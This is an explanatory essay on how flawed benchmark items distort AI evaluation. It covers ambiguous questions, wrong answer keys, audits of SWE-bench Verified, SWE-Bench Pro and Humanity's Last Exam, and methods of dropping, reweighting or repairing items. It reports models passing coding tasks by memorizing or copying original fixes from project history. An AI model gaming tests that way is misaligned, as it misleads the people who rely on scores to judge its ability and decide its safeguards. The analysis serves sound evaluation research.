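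Another option is to choose items for review without looking at model answers. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark about misleading context, annotators checked 150 items chosen this way. The one problem they confirmed was an ambiguity. The question named Jamie Elliott, the supporting text named James Harry Elliott, and it was unclear whether they were the same person. But the annotators took the source facts as given, so they could not have found a key that was factually wrong.

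A small sample can also miss every wrong key. In the worked example, the model agrees with the key on 860 items, of which only 5 have wrong keys. Reviewers who read 100 of the 860 at random would find none of the 5 slightly more than half the time.

### Ambiguous or wrong?

How models disagree gives some clue to the type of flaw. In *ReviewMap* (2026), a panel of models sorted comments from peer reviews into categories. The panel matched the most common choice of five human annotators 95.8% of the time when it was unanimous, but only 56.5% of the time when it was split. If strong models agree with each other and reject the key, a reviewer should suspect a wrong key first. If they split, ambiguity is more likely, though the item may just be hard.

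A reviewer has to read an item to tell whether it is ambiguous or its key is wrong, and answering the question before rating the key helps. The auditor in *From Small to Large* did this, using a rating scale with separate grades for a wrong key, an outdated key, an ambiguous or flawed question, and a correct key with an equally defensible alternative. A reviewer who could choose only "right" or "wrong" would have to misclassify the last of these.

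Looking up where an item came from can also help. Land and Bikel traced a question about the most common way for a virus to kill a cell back to MMLU, where it had four options and the key was programmed cell death. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version, a language model added six more options. One of them described the cell bursting, which textbooks cite about as often as programmed cell death. The key had not changed, but the question now had two defensible answers.

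Human reviewers also disagree about how many items are ambiguous. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), which likewise adds options to existing questions, had two native speakers check the same 200 questions, about half of them flagged in advance as suspicious. The first reviewer recorded more than one correct answer for 47 questions (23.5%). The second did so for 31 and left 25 unresolved, even after corrections that drew on the first reviewer's answers, so the second reviewer's rate could be anywhere from 15.5% to 28%. Neither was a specialist in the subjects tested, and specialists might well have agreed more often.

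## What happens when flawed items are left in?

Evaluators often leave flawed items in because finding them takes a lot of work and a few bad items in a large benchmark seem harmless. The harm is usually small while models are weak. As models improve, the number of flawed items stays the same, so they make up a growing share of the models' remaining errors.

### A growing share of the failures

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are flawed and no model passes them, so ρ = 0.05 and g = 0. Every model then fails 5% of the benchmark because of flaws. A model with accuracy a on the sound items also fails a share (1 − ρ)(1 − a) through its own mistakes. Flaws therefore cause this fraction of its failures:

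ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − a)]

| Accuracy on sound items | Score on the whole benchmark | Share of failures caused by flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

Flawed items make progress hard to see when scores are near the top of the range. If 5% of items are flawed and a model fails all of them, raising its accuracy on the sound items from 90% to 99% means it makes 90% fewer mistakes on those items, but its overall failure rate falls only from 14.5% to about 6%.

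If models pass some of the flawed items, ρ(1 − g) replaces ρ in both places where it stands alone, and the share is smaller. The 5% figure is realistic. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the coding benchmark of that name, gives an estimated error rate of 5–10%, and later audits found higher rates.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 after engineers screened a larger set for flaws. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem (an issue), then writes a change to the code (a patch). The patch must pass hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the problem.

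By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is 82 tasks:

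- 49 (35.5%) had narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the fix.
- 26 (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for features the description never mentions.
- 7 (5.1%) had other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, because the audit was one-sided. The 82 flawed tasks they found are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because they did not review the other 362.

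One of the narrow tasks, pylint-4551, involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the issue, the tool should read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, so that a parameter declared as a string appears as "a : String" in the diagram. The developers who originally fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing a function of that name. The name does not appear in the issue. A model could produce exactly the requested diagram using the same logic in a function with another name. The import would fail, Python would stop before running any test in the file, and the model would get no credit. This is an ambiguous item with an incomplete key, because many solutions are defensible but only some can pass the tests.

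Wide tests check for work that the task description leaves out. In sympy-18199, the original change fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. Because the description has one sensible reading, this flaw is closer to a wrong answer key than to ambiguity. In its next audit, OpenAI renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the description instead of the tests.

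Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests, without using model results to select tasks. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and the task was flagged if both predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though most of those tasks were clear cases.

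The 30 best publicly submitted systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. At these rates, the flagged tasks account for roughly 64% of the systems' failures, although they are less than a quarter of the benchmark. Some of those failures reflect real errors, because the flagged tasks also tend to be harder. To estimate how many were caused by unstated requirements in the tests, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen those requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed, which is about 35% of all the systems' failures. The 35% is an upper limit, because when the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed there too. Most of the ones they inspected missed a case that the original tests had rightly covered.

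### Passing a task that should be almost impossible

If a test requires a name that the description never gives, a model can still pass if the name was in its training data. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

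In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. Django is a widely used web framework with public release notes. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter first appeared in version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not trained on the release notes would have had to guess.

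Flawed items therefore favor models that have seen the original code. If two models each solve 90% of the sound tasks on a benchmark where 82 of 500 tasks are flawed, and neither passes any flawed task, both score 75.2%. If one of them has memorized enough to pass 31 of the flawed tasks, it scores 81.4%, and the leaderboard shows a six-point gap between two models of the same ability.

To check for memorization more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, another model checked for leaks. The exercise shows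 that memorization happened, but not how many points it adds to a score.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model can also guess an unstated detail or work it out from conventions in the project's code, which may explain some of the 31 passes. Their judges flagged four tasks in the group known to be sound, each for a real arbitrary choice such as the order of a list, and nearly all the top systems had passed them. Programmers and models often make the same arbitrary choice. It is harder to explain a match on a new parameter name like `edit_only` that way.

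*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) separates the names that a model could infer from those it could not. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded software tasks, 25 tasks have a test that depends on a name or file path that is neither stated nor inferable. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Ding also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled. One different name is usually enough to make a correct solution fail completely, and Ding finds that these tests favor agents that reproduce the original project's names.

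### How a model scores 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after the audit that produced the 30% figure cited earlier. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents that could run the tests and read the surrounding code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. The two reviews assigned overlapping types of flaw in 74% of cases.

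The best models score 80.3%, which is more than they could get from the sound tasks alone. This is partly because some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. In OpenAI's audit, weak tests were the issue engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
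| Highest possible score from sound tasks alone | 72.6 | 65.9 |
| Points that must come from broken tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Points available from weak tests | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Points still unexplained | 3.6 | 5.0 |

So weak tests can explain more than half, but not all, of the points from broken tasks. The rest must come from tasks that reviewers mainly faulted for something else, such as strict tests or a misleading prompt. Some of these may also have had weak tests, since engineers often gave a task several labels. The table is also calculated as if the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, about 21 of its points would come from broken tasks, using the engineers' count of broken tasks.

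Models can earn such points by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model can pass by copying the original code but not by following the instructions. The article also reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models found the correct solution in the project's change history and copied it.

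OpenAI was not a neutral judge of SWE-Bench Pro. Its GPT-5.5 model had scored just 31 points on it in Artificial Analysis's tests and between 64 and 84 on the other benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, isn't neutral either, but it reached a similar conclusion using a different method. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks, collected three attempts at each from ten model setups, and had a language model decide whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. These rates can't hold for every model and the full benchmark, since a model that wrote only correct patches would then score 76%, below the 80.3% that the best models reached. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and models that copy or memorize the original code would have fewer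 correct patches rejected.

Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the Pro tasks for overly strict tests alone. The researchers had no set of sound Pro tasks for measuring false alarms, so that figure is less reliable than their 23% for Verified. Still, three separate groups have found overly strict tests in a large part of the benchmark.

Weak tests are common in SWE-bench Verified too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (about 20%), and the top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of one early system's patches were wrong but passed. Stronger tests can also reject correct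 patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the original solution in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them.

On SWE-bench Verified, some tests are too strict and others too weak, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that loosening the strict tests would raise a typical top-30 score by up to 9 points, while the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The published score may therefore be closer to the truth than either correction alone suggests, but some tasks are still wrongly marked as solved or failed.

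### What the noise hid on easy questions

Once models score around 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to blame the remaining failures on bad questions and move to a harder benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the questions were to blame. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks and reviewed every one that any of several leading models got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or missing information. They call the revised benchmarks "platinum", meaning that a perfect score should be achievable.

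The developers were often right, since flaws had caused more than half of the errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks where a comparison was possible. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, models made an average of 18.8 errors on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 afterwards.

On GSM8K, the average number of errors per model fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the failures were real. The cleaning removed 26 of the 300 questions as badly written and gave one a new key. Since this eliminated only about five errors per model, the average model must have matched the original key on about 22 of the 27 affected questions. A sensible reader can often guess what a badly written question was meant to ask. Here g was around 0.8, far from the zero assumed at the start of the section.

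After removing the bad questions, Vendrow and colleagues could study the models' real errors and find patterns in them. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students need buses with 6 seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded that whole number up to 738, reasoning that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the examples are weak evidence about current systems. But the failures were consistent and occurred on easy questions, and developers who attributed the last few percent of errors to noise had no reason to look for them.

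The audit was also one-sided, so a platinum benchmark may still contain ambiguous questions that every model interpreted as the writer intended.

### Does noise lower every score alike?

Leaving flawed items in is often defended on the grounds that they hurt all models equally and so preserve the ranking. The algebra supports this only when every model has about the same g. Some evidence suggests that the values of g are often close enough. Ding found that removing the affected tests changed individual scores on SWE-Milestone but left the ranking largely intact. Rankings on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, were also stable after corrections.

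The defense is weaker on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, the top 30 systems would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. These gains are upper limits on the credit lost, so the true changes in rank may be smaller. But in the ranking that Yu and colleagues used, only 2.4 points separated first place from fifth, and slightly uneven losses are enough to reorder systems that close together. Flawed items can easily change which of several good models ranks first, though they are unlikely to put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one.

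Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) observes that a few percentage points often separate the top models on coding leaderboards, and that these scores increasingly influence which models organizations deploy. Anthropic found that the computing resources given to a model during a test could change scores by more than this gap, even without flaws in the tasks.

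### Wrong scores and deployment decisions

If flawed items lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same but the scores would be too low. This matters when a decision depends on how capable a model is, not how it ranks. OpenAI, for example, uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it applies to models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 80% on a coding benchmark in which 16.4% of the tasks were flawed. A model that solved 95% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 79.4% and avoid the safeguards.

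An inflated score may lead a safety team to make the opposite mistake and restrict a model that isn't very capable. That mistake is serious but probably less dangerous. For a company that wants to use the model, an inflated score is the greater risk. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model, unaware that it may have memorized some of the tasks it passed. Weak tests would mislead the director in the same way, since patches that pass them may fail in real use.

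Flawed items also affect people outside the companies. Before the July audit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard of AI capabilities to SWE-Bench Pro, partly to inform discussions of AI safety, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Anyone who relied on those scores would now want to know how they change without the broken tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published overall findings on both benchmarks but no labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot remove the same tasks and recalculate the scores.

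## What happens when ambiguous items are dropped?

If evaluators drop every flawed item, a perfect model can score 100% again, but the score then describes only the kind of item that passes review. This matters mainly when flaws are spread unevenly across a benchmark. They are often more common in harder items, or in requests that real users wrote in a hurry, so dropping them changes what the benchmark measures.

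### How dropping changes the mix

Suppose a benchmark has 600 easy items and 400 hard ones. Reviewers correctly identify 30 of the easy items and 200 of the hard ones as ambiguous and drop them. The share of hard items in the benchmark falls from 40% to 26% (200 of 770).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound easy items | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy on sound hard items | 70% | 60% |
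| Score after dropping | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Score with the original 60:40 mix | 82.0% | 81.6% |

B leads after the review, although A would be slightly ahead on a flawless benchmark with the original mix of items. Giving every model the same credit on the flawed items would not help, since it produces the same ranking as dropping them.

The last row of the table shows a possible repair. The evaluator calculates accuracy separately for easy and hard items, then averages the two, weighted by each group's original share of the items. Each remaining hard item then counts for more, which raises A's standard error from about 1.3 points to 1.5. The repair also assumes that the dropped hard items, if clarified, would have been about as difficult as the ones that stayed. It can't work if the reviewers removed every item of some kind.

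### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Some tasks in the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI selected the Verified set, were unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. It was unclear whether this was a bug or intended. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a later discussion that the model could not see.

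OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and 68.3% were removed in all. Of the roughly 540 tasks left, OpenAI kept 500, taking as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

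GPT-4o's score with the best open-source agent software more than doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

The remaining tasks were somewhat easier. About 22% of the original tasks would have taken more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) in the Verified set. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the review, only about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. This difference isn't surprising, because a long task has more places where a description can be vague or a test too strict.

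But the loss of long tasks can't explain the doubling. Even if GPT-4o had failed every long task, its 16% score on the original benchmark would mean it solved 20.6% of the short ones. At that rate, it would score only 18.7% on a benchmark where 91% of the tasks are short.

OpenAI also compared success rates within each band of estimated working time. If the review had only shifted the mix toward easy tasks, these rates would have stayed the same, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks. This is good evidence that the review removed tasks that were nearly impossible for unfair reasons. It is weaker evidence that the remaining tasks are otherwise typical, because two tasks that take a developer equally long can differ in how much a model has to infer from a vague description.

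Vague descriptions are normal in software work. The scikit-learn developers resolved the `copy` question by discussing it, and a model working for a real user could ask for clarification. A score on SWE-bench Verified mostly measures how well a model fixes clearly described problems, so a company whose bug reports resemble the dropped ones shouldn't expect the same success rate. The strict review also missed flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, which were found later.

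### How strict should a review be?

OpenAI acknowledged that its rule was probably "overzealous", but accepted this to be more confident in the remaining tasks. Suppose each of three reviewers independently notices 70% of real flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound items. If one objection is enough to drop an item, they catch 97% of the flaws but also discard 27% of the sound items. If all three have to object, they discard almost no sound items but catch only 34% of the flaws.

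*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab et al., 2024) compared two such rules on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged whether its answer key was correct, and noted any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from these votes. When the committee had to be unanimous, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% probably had wrong keys, and 0.7% allowed several correct answers. Questions with missing information are underspecified, so up to 4.5% of the questions were ambiguous in the broad sense.

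Med-Gemini, Google's medical model, scored 91.1% on the full exam and 91.8% without these questions. Dropping questions by majority vote removed up to 20.9% of the exam and raised the score to 92.9%.

Both gains are small for the number of questions removed because Med-Gemini had already matched the answer key on most of those questions. If the three groups do not overlap, the unanimous rule dropped 7.4% of the exam, and the scores imply that the model had matched the key on about 82% of the questions dropped under that rule and about 84% of those dropped under the majority rule. Both rates are lower than its accuracy on the questions that were kept.

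Even a small gain can distort a comparison if only one model receives it. The previous best system, GPT-4 with specialized prompting, had scored 90.2% on the full exam, 0.9 points behind Med-Gemini. Comparing that score with Med-Gemini's 92.9%, which comes from a different set of questions, would make the lead look three times as large, at 2.7 points. Saab and colleagues compared the full-exam scores.

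Requiring agreement can be stricter still. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which grades financial research reports against yes-or-no criteria, kept a criterion only if three AI judges agreed with each other on every one of the 10 reports written for a query. Of 14,450 criteria, 3,687 (25.5%) passed. A few close calls are enough to produce a figure that low. If the judges had an 87% chance of agreeing on any one report, they would agree on all ten only about a quarter of the time.

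Requiring judges to agree also favors obvious criteria. The makers then removed another 1,087 criteria that did not help to distinguish one product's reports from another's, most of which the reports always met. Judges are more likely to disagree about the depth of an analysis than about whether the report gives a revenue figure, so a rule that requires agreement probably discards some of the criteria that matter most to a reader.

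### What a cleaned mathematics benchmark leaves out

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version, Omni-MATH-2, for which a mathematician read every problem twice. The revision edited 647 problems (14.6%), some only for formatting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard. Removing the tagged problems leaves a filtered set of 4,181.

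Most of the tagged problems are not ambiguous. The largest group is 115 problems that require a proof. Their instructions are clear, but the answer key may contain only a phrase such as "Proven", and an automatic judge that compares final answers cannot check an argument. Another 54 require an estimate, which the original contest graded by how close it was to the correct value. Dropping these problems is reasonable with such a judge, but the filtered set then contains no proof problems, and reweighting the remaining problems cannot restore them.

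Another 61 problems were supposed to come with an image, but it was often missing. On 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it did not have enough information, and the researchers confirmed that it was right. One automatic judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. Dropping the problems removes this unfair penalty, but the filtered set can't distinguish a model that notices a missing diagram from a less useful one that invents its contents.

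Ballon and colleagues then graded five models on the filtered set with two judges: Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade this benchmark, and the more capable GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first and raised its score by 6.5 points. Dropping the 247 tagged problems could have raised its score by at most 5.0 points, even if Gemini had failed them all. The gap between the judges' scores also grew with difficulty. For Gemini, it was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points on the hardest quarter.

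Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding flawed problems, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. These errors came from the grader, so dropping ambiguous problems would not fix them.

The same check found flaws in 14 of the 100 supposedly clean problems. Three were badly posed, which became clear only when someone tried to solve them, and 11 had wrong or incomplete keys. In one of those 11, the task was to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) works too, because 85 is divisible by 17. GPT-5 gave the full, infinite family of solutions, but the grader, GPT-5 mini, followed the key and marked it wrong. Ballon and colleagues had not systematically checked the keys, so the filtered set probably contains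 more errors of this kind.

### Deleting a question after an exam

Exam boards faced this choice long before AI developers did. In 1982 the makers of the SAT, the US college admissions test, had to rescore 300,000 tests because of one question, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). It asked how many times a small circle revolves as it rolls once around a larger one. The intended answer was 3, but the correct answer was 4 because the trip around the larger circle adds one revolution.

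Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) found in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* that the problem could count as ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference, although it also looks like a case of a wrong answer key. The small circle turns four times for a stationary observer, but three times relative to the line joining the two centers, which itself turns once.

Test makers have used "deletion" to mean either leaving a question unscored or counting every response as correct, including a blank. *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test* (Dorans, 1983) applies the term to both treatments and uses SAT data to study how each affects equating, the conversion of raw points to a scale on which different editions of a test are comparable. Crediting everyone gives each candidate one more raw point than leaving the question unscored. Only a newly calculated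 conversion can offset that extra point. AI benchmarks usually report percentages with no conversion, so the difference stays in the score.

*A Practical Guide to Grade Adjustment or Curving* (Mehvar, 2025) shows the effect with simulated students on a 25-question exam. One student has 9 points, including one for the flawed question, and another has 13 points but missed that question.

| | Original score | Question dropped | Everyone credited |
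|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 36.0% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Second student | 52.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

Dropping the question lowers the first student's score. Crediting everyone lowers no one's score and leaves a slightly narrower gap between the two students than dropping the question does, just as constant credit does between models.

Mehvar recommends dropping a question only when it is so badly flawed that even the students whose answers matched the key did not deserve the point. If a question has several correct answers, the examiner can accept them all. FIU's *Questions Dropped from Exams* (2018), a medical school policy last revised in 2025, also accepts either answer when two are correct. If a question is poorly written or unfair, the policy gives every student the point. Despite the policy's title, both kinds of question still count toward the exam total.

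German state medical exams combine dropping with credit. Möltner (2018) explains in *Dealing with flawed items in examinations* that a question with two defensible answers counts only for candidates who chose one of them. Suppose 2 of 320 questions have two defensible answers, the pass mark is 60%, and a candidate got 190 of the other 318 right.

- With no defensible answer to either flawed question, the candidate needs 191 of 318 and fails.
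- With one, the candidate has 191 of 319 but needs 192, and still fails.
- With both, the candidate has 192 of 320, needs 192, and passes.

Exam boards sometimes go further to protect candidates. *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that when the College Board dropped a flawed writing question from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, it changed only the scores that would rise. That is fair to students who took the test in good faith, but it would be a poor rule for a leaderboard. Models don't need to be protected from losing undeserved points, and raising some scores without lowering others distorts the comparison. An evaluator who drops an item should drop it for every model, including those whose scores fall as a result.

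### Giving uninformative items less weight

An evaluator can also keep every item available but rely less on those that reveal little about ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do this with item response theory. The information that an item provides about a model is

I = α²P(1 − P)

where α is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of getting it right. Information is highest when P is 50%. At that point an item with α = 2 provides 1 unit and an item with α = 0.5 provides 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. If the first item were so easy that the model's ability exceeded its difficulty by 3, it would provide only about 0.01.

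Fluid Benchmarking estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models. It then tests a new model one item at a time, always choosing the item that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability. The final score is the last ability estimate, which accounts for the difficulty and discrimination of the chosen items. Items with wrong answer keys usually discriminate poorly, so the procedure rarely selects them. Random samples of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions, compared with 0.01 in the samples that Fluid Benchmarking chose. This result concerns labeling errors, and Hofmann and colleagues did not test ambiguous questions separately.

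They also tested whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures a similar ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places when models were scored by accuracy on a random sample, and by 10.1 with Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, and a random sample scored with item response theory had an error of 8.4. Careful selection therefore helps mainly when the test is short. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found the same pattern on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, where random selection did as well as adaptive selection at about 50 items. AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive method soon runs out of them.

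A sound question about a rare skill can also discriminate poorly, and the method would then neglect it. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes a benchmark of emotional influences on decisions, guards against this by auditing content as well as statistics. It checks that the remaining items still cover every family of tasks and a range of roles and scenarios, because items can fit a statistical model well while representing only a small part of the behavior they are meant to measure.

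The method can also favor an ambiguous item. If stronger models happen to give the 1989 date for *The Simpsons*, the question will appear to separate strong models from weak ones well, and a model that gives the equally defensible 1987 date will lose credit.

Items that none of the 102 models solved cause a different problem. The procedure assigns them all the same maximum difficulty, and a new model stronger than all 102 is soon tested on them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from newer models, which would separate the difficult items from the extremely difficult ones. But some of these items may be unsolved because their keys are wrong. If the newer models don't match those keys either, the items will keep their maximum difficulty until someone checks them.

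## What happens when items are relabeled or rewritten?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that published research directly contradicted the answer key on 29% (±3.7 points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions, and that these answers were probably wrong. Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, then checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

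The way the makers chose questions probably contributed. A question qualified only if leading models got it wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The key is oganesson, and laboratories have made only five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Whether the key is wrong depends on what counts as a noble gas, so this item is at least partly ambiguous.

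Dropping the bad questions would have been the quickest remedy. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to repair them instead.

### A two-stage review of HLE

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each item's question, answer and written solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They kept an item unchanged only if they found no problem with its question or its answer, and 668 items passed.

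In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, as did models. The in-house experts chose one version or combined several, changing as little as possible, and certified 1,143 revised items. They could not settle the remaining 689, which Zhai and colleagues published as a separate "uncertain" set, with notes on why the items were uncertain and what expertise was needed to resolve them.

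Only 27% of the items passed the first stage, but not all the others had wrong keys. Many of the revised items had faults only in the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. Most faults in the answers were incorrect answers, which made up roughly 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. In mathematics, chemistry and computer science, the most common faults in the question text were notation or formatting errors. Physics was the only subject where the most common question fault was ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified wording, at 57%. HLE-Verified is therefore mainly evidence about wrong keys.

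### The questions nobody could settle

The share of items that reviewers could settle varied greatly by subject. The table covers only items that failed the first stage and shows the share whose question or answer reviewers still judged valid.

| Subject | Valid question | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 59.6% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 58.6% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% |
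| Physics | 30.0% | under 30% |
| Engineering | 22–27% | under 30% |
| Humanities and social science | 22–27% | under 30% |

In mathematics and biology, most of the other answers were plainly wrong (36.8% and 38.2% of the total). In the last three subjects, reviewers labeled most of the other answers "uncertain".

Some of this pattern comes from the design of the review. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer objectively, and recruited specialists in those fields. A humanities question could end up in the uncertain set because nobody on the project was qualified to judge it. The physics results are more informative because the reviewers tried to repair those questions and still left about two thirds of the failed ones unresolved.

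Dropping all 689 uncertain items would remove far more of the engineering and humanities questions than of the mathematics questions, so the score would come from a narrower exam.

### What the revision did to scores

Zhai and colleagues ran the models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the revision, and averaged the results. "Revised items" in this table are those whose question or answer changed.

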